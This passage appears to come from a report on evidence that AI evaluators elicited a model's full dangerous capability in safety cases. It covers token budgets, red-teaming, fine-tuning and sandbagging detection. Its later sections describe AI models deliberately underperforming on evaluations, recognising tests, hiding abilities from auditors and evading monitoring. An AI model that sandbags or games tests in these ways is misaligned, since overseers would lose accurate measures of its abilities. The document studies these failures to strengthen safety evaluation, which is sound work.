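| C7.x | The evaluators did not under-elicit the model | Further claims (C8.1 and C8.2) |
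| C8.x | Prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only key sources | Nothing |

So a developer who turns adequacy into a subclaim replaces one assumption with another. Goemans and colleagues describe C8.x as "an assumption unsupported by evidence", and do the same for C5.x.

C2.x depends on every attack being either conventional or novel, but the paper's glossary leaves a gap between the two. It defines conventional attacks as those whose techniques are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as those that use speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. A technique that a researcher has published but no criminal has used fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional would be enough to make C2.x true by logic.

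C8.x is harder to defend because under-elicitation might have a source that is neither prosaic nor sandbagging. Refusals are an obvious candidate, but accepting one is prosaic under-elicitation, which C8.1 covers. A model that openly declines a hacking task because its developer trained it to is not sandbagging. However, an inability argument has to hold without safeguards, and an attacker may get past the refusal by rewording the request or fine-tuning the model. Evaluators who accept the refusal have therefore done less than the attacker could do.

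A broken tool probably belongs under C8.1 too. Goemans and colleagues describe prosaic under-elicitation as a lack of rigour, and rigorous evaluators would read the transcripts and fix the tool. However, they also want the second look at the result (E7.1) to catch errors in running the test, and E7.1 supports C7.1. That placement is awkward because if a reviewer discovers that the command line was broken, C7.x is false but C7.1 is still true, since the model did solve only 6 tasks.

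A degraded server is a more serious problem for C8.x. Suppose the evaluators reach the model through a server that, without their knowledge, runs a compressed, weaker version of it. Their prompts and scaffold are as good as any attacker's, and the transcripts look like those of an ordinary weak model. The glossary defines prosaic under-elicitation as elicitation efforts that fall short of what the attacker could foreseeably manage. These evaluators' efforts don't fall short, and the attacker does better with the same prompts because the public service runs the full model. By that definition, the degraded server is a third source and C8.x is false, even if one could call it a lack of rigour not to check the server.

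The word "foreseeably" leaves another gap, because an attacker may find a trick that no evaluator could reasonably have expected. The score would then understate what the attacker can get from the model, even if the evaluators were careful and the model did not sandbag. Reading the risk model as requiring only foreseeable elicitation would save C7.x, but it would make elicitation adequate by definition, and the model could still have the dangerous ability.

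The developer could repair C8.x in the same way as C2.x, by defining prosaic under-elicitation as all under-elicitation that isn't sandbagging. C8.x would then be true by logic, but C8.1 would become a much bigger claim, and the evidence in the template would no longer cover it. Neither leaderboards nor fine-tuning on the same faulty server can show that the server was running the full model. The developer would need new evidence, such as a comparison between the test server's answers and those of the public service. A less drastic repair would keep C8.x as an assumption but make it smaller, by adding a claim C8.3, "the evaluators tested the full-strength model", with that comparison as its evidence.

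In their conclusion, Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

### A later template

The AI Security Institute expects inability claims to remain useful even when developers rely on safeguards. For example, a developer who argues that safeguards prevent misuse will still have to argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Such a safety case would also need an elicitation branch.

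In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to build a general kit of claims, arguments and evidence for AI safety cases. Most of the team are researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The kit includes "capability-limited" claims, which are claims that a system cannot do something. Some of these depend on outside controls, such as cutting off internet access, and others on properties of the model itself.

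None of the claim types in the kit is about elicitation. The closest thing is a set of general criteria for evidence: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases don't state such criteria, and they want every developer who uses their template to do so. Under "coverage", the developer of the 40-task test could list the scaffolds the team tried. But the form would look just as complete if the developer listed only the kinds of cyberattack in the test and never mentioned elicitation. By contrast, the template of Goemans and colleagues gives a reviewer a specific claim, C7.x, to ask about.

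The kit also has a pattern for systems whose abilities are discovered only through testing. It treats this discovery as continuous, and the developer documents it as part of the evidence and links it to monitoring. This is realistic, but it mainly helps to correct an under-elicited result after the fact, and whoever decides on the release still needs to know how far to trust the 6.

The two templates differ most in how they treat refusals. One of Lee and colleagues' sample arguments pairs the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, with the statement that its training makes it refuse forbidden requests in the tested scenarios. Suppose the model in the 40-task test refused 20 of the 34 tasks it failed. The refusals would count as evidence of inability in this sample argument, but in an argument that must hold without safeguards, the model's ability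 on those 20 tasks would be unknown. It might have solved 10 of them, which would raise its score from 6 to 16.

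## What evidence shows that evaluators tried hard enough?

In the cyber template, the main support for "the evaluators did not under-elicit the model" is the evaluators' own report on what they did. The developer of the 40-task test could put two quite different things in that report. "Six people spent 400 hours on this" is evidence of effort. "The last 200 hours did not add a single solved task" is evidence of result, because it gives some idea of how much ability the evaluators may have missed. The developer might write, for instance:

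| | Evidence of effort | Evidence of result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scaffolds | "We tried 30 prompts and five scaffolds." | "The last three scaffolds each added less than one task." |
| Budget | "Each run could use 50 million tokens." | "The model solved nothing new after 8 million." |
| Fine-tuning | "We trained the model on 300 solved tasks." | "The training added one task, and more training added none." |
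| Red-teaming | "Six people spent 400 hours." | "They found nothing in the last 200." |
| Expertise | "Two of the six break into networks for a living." | "On a public test, our scaffold came within 2% of the best published score." |

A reviewer who sees only the middle column can't tell whether 400 hours went into productive work or were spent with a broken tool. The right-hand column is more informative, but a score can also stop rising because the evaluators ran out of ideas.

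Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because there will always be some way left to improve a model's performance. The paper aims for about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would carry out, so the evidence has to show that the evaluators did at least that much.

### Searching for better prompts and scaffolds

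Changing the scaffold can greatly raise a score. Petrov and Volkov (2025) recall in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that the success rate on buffer overflows, a classic kind of memory bug, was originally 5% in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test. Google's Project Zero later reached 100% with straightforward changes to the scaffold. On another hacking test, InterCode-CTF, the highest published score for GPT-4o was 40% before a team reached 92% with the same model in five weeks.

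The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist for elicitation. Its researchers choose a baseline to compare against, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a pilot study. They fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might still help. They also record what didn't work, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat it. Reviewers should want this record too, because they can't tell from a report that describes only the most successful scaffold how many alternatives the team tried, if any.

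The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, gives similar advice to outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. It recommends splitting the test items into three sets that don't overlap:

- An exploratory set of 2 to 5 items, on which the evaluators try things by hand and read the answers.
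- A tuning set with 70 to 80% of the items, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with the remaining 20 to 30%, which they leave alone until they have finished tuning. They report only the score on this set.

The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items matters more. They would not suit the 40-task test, where they leave as few as 8 tasks for the final score. If all tasks were equally hard, a model at the danger threshold of 40% would still have about an 11% chance of solving at most one of the 8. Its chance of solving at most 6 of 40 would be below 0.1%. The developer would do better to keep all 40 tasks for the final score and tune on others, as in the earlier example with 20 development tasks.

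Tuning on the tasks in the final score can inflate that score. Suppose the evaluators try five equally good prompts on the 40 tasks, and the model has a 15% chance of solving each task with any of them. It will solve 6 tasks per prompt on average, but the scores will vary by chance, and the best of the five will average between 8 and 9. If the evaluators pick that prompt and report its score, luck will have added two or three tasks on average.

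Although that error seems harmless in a safety case because it makes the model look more capable than it is, the evaluators may also choose a scaffold full of hints for these particular tasks over a more general one that would do better against real targets. Worse, if they watch the final score while they work, they can stop at 14, knowing that another round of improvements might bring it to 16. Keeping a set of tasks that nobody looks at until the end prevents this. The network considers tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

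Evaluators still have to read the failed runs. If a server crashed during three of the 40 tasks, they should fix it and rerun those tasks, since the crash had nothing to do with the model. But if they also rewrite the prompt because the model chose a poor strategy, they are tuning on the reported tasks. According to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. For an inability argument, the opposite mistake is more dangerous, such as concluding that the model can't hack when it failed because of a garbled tool output.

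A good record of the search lists every change, including discarded settings, with its reason and effect. The network also asks for the model version, the provider and the full logs. It warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of the model, as the faulty server in the last section did, and advises evaluators to compare their exploratory results with the developer's published scores. With 2 to 5 items, though, this comparison can catch only gross faults. If a model that normally solves 60% of such items now solves 40%, it would get 2 out of 5 right instead of 3, a difference evaluators would not notice.

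The network's document deals with automated tests such as question sets, and leaves the design of scaffolds for hacking tests and other long tasks to other guides. A developer who says "we followed international best practice" may therefore be right about the prompts and records, but this is little evidence of adequate work on the scaffold, the part of the setup that raised the InterCode-CTF score from 40% to 92%.

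### Budgets and rising curves

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, which are roughly pieces of words, that a model may read and write per task. Until late 2025, the cap seldom mattered much in cyber tests, because models got stuck early. AISI and the security company Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than such tests typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

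AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In one AISI evaluation, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI's range as evidence that budgets matter. It reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget.

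A score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. On the 40-task test, that would be 2 tasks solved at first and 12 at the larger budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes between four and five doublings, so each adds about 2 tasks. Two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would bring the model to about the 16-task threshold.

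The evaluators stopped at 50 million tokens, so they can't know whether the model would eventually solve 16 tasks or whether the curve would flatten first, perhaps at 60 million. They do know that the model can solve at least 12. More tokens can't lower that count, because a task stays counted once the model has solved it. The developer can truthfully write "12 tasks at 50 million tokens", but the evidence doesn't support "the model cannot solve 16".

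The attacker in the cyber template, a data analyst with $1,000, could afford the larger budget if costs grow in line with the token limit. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a run with 200 million tokens would cost about $40, and $1,000 would pay for 25 of them.

AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators can avoid wasting money by finding the budget at which the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) is lowest. Beyond that point, a growing share of the tokens goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. This method seems sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a poor stopping rule for an inability argument, because a state may be willing to keep making attempts that are poor value.

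Caps also distort a test because the longest tasks reach them first, and these may be the ones closest to a serious attack. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the newest models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human working time to 14. AISI has checked the link between human time and tokens only for cyber and software tasks, and human time is a rough measure of difficulty.

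### When a flat curve means something

If the curve levels off well below the threshold, the developer has much better evidence. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. But a curve can be flat because of how the evaluators set up the test.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, from software engineering to medicine. They gave the models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budgets and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. They ran the main experiment both with and without telling the models whether each answer was right.

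Scores on several benchmarks, including one for difficult mathematics, kept rising well past the usual token budgets. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that a turn limit or a timeout may cause an apparent plateau. Suppose the 40-task developer allows 50 million tokens, but the software ends each run after 200 turns, when the model has used 8 million. The curve will be flat from 8 million to 50 million because no run used more than 8 million tokens. The record should therefore state why each failed run ended.

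Knowing that an answer was wrong also helped the models search further, particularly on two of the benchmarks. A real attacker usually has this information. If evaluators withhold it, their model may give up or repeat failed attempts where the attacker's model would continue searching.

Chance can also make a curve look flat. Suppose a model needs more than 10 million tokens for 8% of tasks, the share AISI found. In a test with only 10 tasks, there is a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) that none of them needs that many, and the curve will be flat beyond 10 million tokens. With 40 tasks, that chance is under 4%.

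McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as deliberately simple. Their curves are meant to show the least that such methods can get out of a model, so a better scaffold might still improve performance after a curve levels off.

### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

OpenAI's playbook calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". If performance is still improving when evaluators have done all that is feasible, OpenAI says they should call their result a lower bound. They should also report the tools, scaffold, number of attempts, tokens, time and cost, and explain why the setup credibly represents the real case. The playbook gives the example of OpenAI's own GPT-5.5, which did better on long cyber tasks when the scaffold summarised earlier work to keep the important parts available.

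OpenAI is advising others on how to test its own products, so a reviewer should consider whom the advice favours. Its main point is more credible because it goes against the company's immediate interest, since better elicitation makes OpenAI's models look more dangerous. But OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to elicit its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. An evaluator who does only that will mostly find capabilities that OpenAI already knows how to elicit.

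The wording is also open to interpretation. OpenAI asks for the strongest credible setup that "a capable user would reasonably use", which is less than a state would use. The word "avoidable" leaves unclear who could have avoided the problem. If an outside team had too little time or access, it could not have avoided under-elicitation, though perhaps the developer could have. The score is equally uninformative whether or not the problem counts as avoidable.

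The playbook also warns against treating every gain as ability. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, first estimated this length at about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. People then read the successful runs and found that the model had succeeded in some of them by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those runs, the estimate was about 6 hours. A team that reports a large gain from its new scaffold should therefore read the successful runs.

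### Fine-tuning the model as an attacker would

Fine-tuning matters most for models with public weights, such as the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make these models as dangerous as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity by having each practise tasks from its field with suitable tools. They then compared both versions with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

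Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both fields under its own risk framework. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available, but did not substantially advance it. Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

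To accept most elicitation evidence, a reviewer must believe that the evaluators kept up with the attackers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model stayed below "High" despite the company's "field-leading training stack". The evaluators were probably ahead in this case, since few attackers can match OpenAI at training models. The result is a strong argument that an attacker with less skill and computing power who uses similar methods would also fail to reach "High". The argument is weaker for a state with private data, and attackers may catch up as training methods improve after the release.

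Of the two comparisons, only the one with o3 supports an inability argument, and it depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below "High". If OpenAI under-elicited o3 when making that judgement, gpt-oss could do worse than o3 and still be dangerous. The comparison with other public models suggests that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers can already get. That may be a good reason to release it, but it would hold even if all these models were dangerous.

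OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group conducted the review described in the model card. An outside reviewer would want to see more than the group's conclusion. They would want to know how the scores changed during training and whether they had stopped rising, whether the practice tasks resembled the test tasks without overlapping them, and whether the training damaged other abilities that the model needed for the tests. The 40-task developer could answer such questions with a training curve and the scores from before and after training, without publishing anything that would help an attacker repeat the training.

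Fine-tuning can also limit a model's performance when evaluators train it to copy people. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do better with strategies no human would use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to imitate those participants might lose a habit that worked well for it. Training by practice, as in the gpt-oss study, avoids copying people, but the model has to find a good strategy by chance before training can reinforce it.

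### How many people, and how good?

The most obvious evidence of effort is the number of hours worked by the red team, the group of people who play the attacker. Redwood Research suggests interpreting those hours by comparing the team's labour and skills with those of the people it stands in for. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The same team could not stand in for everyone who tinkers with public models, although it can read whatever they publish.

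By this measure, 400 hours looks generous compared with the several weeks available to the data analyst in the cyber template. But more than one such analyst may try. Suppose a model has a weakness that only one person in a hundred would think of using. A red team of six has a 94% chance of missing it, but if 1,000 people attack independently, at least one will almost certainly find it. The developer therefore has to estimate how many attackers there are, as well as how good each one is.

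AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sorts testing into three tiers by effort. The lightest tier consists of automated tests that take a few days. The standard tier takes one to two weeks and adds manual elicitation. The highest can take several weeks and includes full red-teaming by experts. Testers move up a tier if the results are concerning or surprising.

This saves a lot of expert time, but if weak elicitation in the first tier makes a model look harmless after three days of automated tests, the experts who might have shown otherwise never test it. AISI listed it as an open question whether the lower tiers produce such false negatives. It also noted that its red teams usually tried each scenario only once. AISI said at the time that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

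To learn how much expertise matters, researchers could give experts and novices the same model, tasks and number of hours. The two hacking competitions that Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, describe are much looser, since each team designed its own agent and nobody assigned people to groups. They are still instructive, because teams with very different amounts of effort faced the same challenges:

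| Agent | Preparation | First event (20 challenges) | Second event (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours of development | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours of development | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Ready-made agent with a prompt for hacking contests | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Scaffold from an earlier study | 14 | 2 |

In the first event, 17 hours of work produced as good a result as 500. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so the event could hardly distinguish between them and doesn't show that the other 483 hours were useless. The person who built Imperturbable had also used the 17 hours well. Most of the prompt changes addressed specific bad habits, such as guessing the answer from the question's wording instead of inspecting the files.

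The second event was hard enough to separate the agents. Palisade's did badly because about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. The Claude Code agent, which had matched CAI a week earlier, now solved a quarter as many challenges as CAI. If only Palisade had entered, someone might have concluded that AI agents could solve at most 5 of the 62 challenges. The experts were the same as before, and the problem would have shown up in the transcripts but not in any record of their hours or qualifications.

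### What a second team adds

Petrov and Volkov conclude that developers should not rely on a single team, and propose paying bounties to outsiders who get more out of a model. If several capable teams try to beat the developer's score and fail, that is strong evidence that the developer tried hard enough. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence if no capable team tried to claim it. For Petrov and Volkov's own competition, which had a prize pool of only $7,500, Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for hacking. None accepted, though another such start-up entered on its own initiative. A developer who reports an unclaimed bounty should therefore also report who tried to claim it.

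A reviewer needs to know which tasks each team solved, not only how many. Suppose the evaluators in the 40-task test solved 6 tasks and an outside team with its own scaffold solved 7. If the outside team solved the same 6 and one more, the two teams succeeded on nearly the same tasks, which helps confirm the evaluators' result. If the teams have only 2 tasks in common, the model has solved 11 different tasks across the two teams' attempts, and a third team might well add more.

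Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish are in the next. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by that count. For the 40-task test, an overlap of 6 tasks solved by both teams gives an estimate of 6 × 7 / 6 = 7 tasks within the model's reach. An overlap of 2 gives 6 × 7 / 2 = 21, which is above the threshold of 16 even though neither team solved more than 7.

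The formula assumes that the teams worked independently and that all the tasks within reach are equally hard. In practice, both teams will tend to solve the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. An estimate of 21 is therefore a clear warning, but an estimate of 7 is only mildly reassuring. It is even less reassuring if both teams started with the developer's scaffold and elicitation advice, because they are then likely to miss the same tasks.

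Kaur's formula requires the probability that the team would bring out a dangerous ability if the model has one. A developer could estimate this by giving the team several older models with published scores and counting how often the team comes close to the best of those scores in its usual time. The estimate would probably be too high, because the techniques behind those scores are now public, and nobody has published the techniques for a new model.

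## Can evidence rule out a model that underperforms on purpose?

Almost all the evidence in the last section depends on the model trying to solve the tasks. Suppose the model in the 40-task test could solve 20 tasks but deliberately stops at 6. The evaluators' last 200 hours of work will not raise its score, the curve will stay flat however many tokens they allow, and an outside team with its own scaffold will also measure about 6. The developer can then give the reviewer evidence that looks strong but is all consistent with the model being dangerous.

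More effort helps against prosaic under-elicitation because each new scaffold has some chance of bringing out the missing ability. It helps much less against sandbagging, and Kaur's formula can be used to estimate the limit. The careful team from the first section had a 90% chance of getting a dangerous model to 16 tasks. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten would sandbag, and that the team would get such a model to 16 tasks only 5% of the time, the same rate as for a harmless model. A low score then lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 16%, instead of about 10%. Even a team that always got dangerous models that don't sandbag to 16 tasks couldn't lower it below about 9%. That remaining risk comes entirely from sandbagging, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence to address it. The cyber template therefore sensibly gives sandbagging its own claim, C8.2.

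Evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is hard to get. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is harder to detect than other bad behaviour, because evaluators have to compare the model's performance with its true ability, which they may not know.

Neuropsychologists detect faked symptoms with a method that avoids this problem, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries it on AI models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing gets about a quarter of the answers right. On 40 questions, guessing produces 3 or fewer correct answers only about once in 200 tests, so a person with such a score probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The method also can't work on the 40 hacking tasks, because a model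 without the ability already gets zero, the lowest possible score.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't settle the question either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked five ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Three correctly denied it every time, but Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to it on 3 questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 6.

### Models with a known hidden ability

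Researchers can test elicitation methods on models in which they have deliberately hidden a known ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the results with the models' scores with the password.

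Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in the others too, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When the researchers had no good demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, training by reward still often recovered the ability, but less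 reliably.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues summarise two later studies in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues locked a model more firmly, so that prompts no longer recovered its programming ability, but fine-tuning still did. Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all the hidden ability of their models using only a weaker model, which first supplied worked examples and then judged the answers. If this result holds up, it matters a good deal for safety cases, because evaluators of a very capable model may have only a weaker one to help them.

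### AISI's auditing game

The researchers in those experiments knew which models were hiding something, but a real evaluator wouldn't, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest at AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked sandbaggers. A blue team had 160 working hours to find them without training the models, then another 80 hours with training allowed. The blue team could compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest.

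| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but fond of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a padded copy of the honest small model | 95% | 95% |

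The team's stated probabilities are probably more extreme than its real opinions, because the rules rewarded going above 90% for sandbaggers and below 50% for other models. But without training, the team was right only about Oak, and it wrote "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was most suspicious of Yew, which was its honest reference model with extra layers that made it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that size and took Yew's ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

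The team had mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts. Odd habits made harmless models look like sandbaggers, and some prompts improved harmless models as much as sandbaggers. The team also used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also flagged Baobab because of its double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on their results.

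In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team suspected Oak too, correctly, but dropped the suspicion because it ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on the hacking tasks. It classified only two of the five models correctly, and one of the two it cleared was a sandbagger. When the researchers later tried the method on Oak, its hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points.

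Oak's password unlocks only 13 points on that test, so the training brought out more than the red team had hidden. The training also raised the harmless Baobab's score on a science exam by 10 points. A gain from training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, or show how much it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

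An inability argument only needs any sandbagging to be removed. Suppose the 40-task developer fine-tunes the model on solved tasks and its score rises from 6 to 9. The model may have deliberately failed the three extra tasks before, or it may have just learned to do them, but 9 is still well below the threshold of 16. If the score rises to 20, the argument fails whichever explanation is right. C8.2, "There was no sandbagging", is therefore a stronger claim than the developer needs. "Sandbagging did not keep the score below 16" would be enough, and a score of 9 after fine-tuning is evidence for it.

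The narrower claim also avoids disputes about motive. Taylor and colleagues mention that developers might cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to erase dangerous knowledge. Few people would call that deliberate, but an attacker could still recover the ability, and training on solved tasks may reveal it.

The demonstrations have to resemble the test, though. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and training it on a solution to one kind of task improved its performance on most others. But Oak's hacking score didn't change when the researchers trained it on other kinds of task. Training the models to stop refusing requests helped with neither. If the 40 tasks include attacks on websites and attacks on industrial machinery, the developer needs solved examples of both. If nobody has solved a task, there is no correct solution to train on, and that may be the kind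 of task that would reveal a dangerous ability.

### From built models to natural ones

No model has yet sandbagged for its own reasons under conditions where researchers could check exactly how much it was hiding, so they have to test elicitation on models trained to underperform, which may be easier to unlock. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that it was trained to follow, whereas a natural sandbagger might decide from the situation when to hold back. Greenblatt and colleagues also suspect that the hidden ability is easier to recover in their models because they trained the models to be good at the task before locking them. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small.

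In another respect, the built models may be too hard to detect. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without thinking about it, so their written reasoning contained nothing incriminating. A natural sandbagger may have to work out which tasks to fail and how, and might do so where evaluators can read it. Taylor and colleagues expect that today's models would not reliably avoid detection without special training, but they say they can't be sure. Both of their sandbaggers came from the same base model, and they tested only one blue team on ten models, including those in an easier practice round, which is too few to calculate error rates.

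Finke and colleagues found that training easily recovered the hidden abilities of earlier models built to underperform, but a model they had built to resist elicitation mostly kept its ability hidden. They had prepared it for most of the methods they then used, and they think stronger methods might succeed. Nobody knows whether a model that sandbags without having been built to would be more like this one or Cedar. A developer who reports that a method recovered hidden abilities in built models should therefore state how hard those models were to elicit. Success on the easy ones is only a minimum test, and a method that fails it is poor support for C8.2.

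### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Another approach is to give a model a reason to underperform and see whether it does. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did this with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, the model had information that high scores might block its release or lead to unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability. It still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third.

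However, in 52% of the samples with this incentive, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised its behaviour was being tested (evaluation awareness), compared with 0% without the incentive.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarizes the results in one sentence, reporting no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with earlier models. The system card that OpenAI released with GPT-5.5 in April has more detail. The 52% comes only from the third set of questions, where the model had an incentive to score below 50%. Across all of Apollo's tests, the share was 22.1%, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. Apollo also noted that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had tested that did not sandbag on any task in this group.

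The model may have been honest only because it recognised the test. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples whose reasoning showed no sign of awareness, accuracy in those samples would still be above 99%, so the model did not underperform in them. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so this doesn't show that it would have behaved the same way if it had been unaware.

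Signs that a model is aware of being tested don't establish that it is changing its behaviour because of the test. Apollo Research first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often when it showed awareness of an alignment test, which suggested that it was behaving well because it was being tested. A second analysis in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* traced this pattern to differences between the scenarios. Within most scenarios there was no significant link, and in one the model deceived more often when it showed awareness. As a better experiment, Apollo proposed inserting or suppressing such thoughts in the model's reasoning to see whether its behaviour changes.

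The difference between 52% and 0% also suggests that the incentive revealed to the model that it was being tested. This is a problem for the method because evaluators must give a model a motive to test whether it responds to one, and a crude motive makes the test easy to recognize.

Even a perfect result on Apollo's test would leave a gap in the safety case. The test supports the claim that GPT-5.5 doesn't tend to sandbag when it has a reason to, but C8.2 is about whether it sandbagged on the particular test that the developer relies on. For example, the same system card reports results on 20 research problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.5 scored no higher than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the best result of the three models compared, at 5.8%. The scores are probably low because the problems are extremely hard. But the near-perfect scores on Apollo's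 questions can't confirm this, because a model could answer those honestly and still hold back on the research problems.

### What remains of the 2024 view

Developers can no longer treat C8.2 almost as a formality, as Goemans and colleagues could in 2024 when they wrote that the best models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Apollo reported that o3 and o4-mini sandbagged in April 2025 when this helped them reach a goal, that GPT-5 did so to avoid losing abilities it needed for a goal, and that a test version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also underperformed strategically. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found more strategic underperformance when researchers strengthened the models' awareness of being evaluated. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed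 it to evade monitoring. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

These findings mostly come from situations that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour. They show that models can sandbag, which was in doubt under the 2024 view, but not that any model has spoiled a real test of dangerous abilities. GPT-5.5's results also suggest that the tendency doesn't simply grow with ability. Anyone writing a safety case now therefore has to argue that the model didn't sandbag, or openly assume it, because they can't claim that the model would be unable to.

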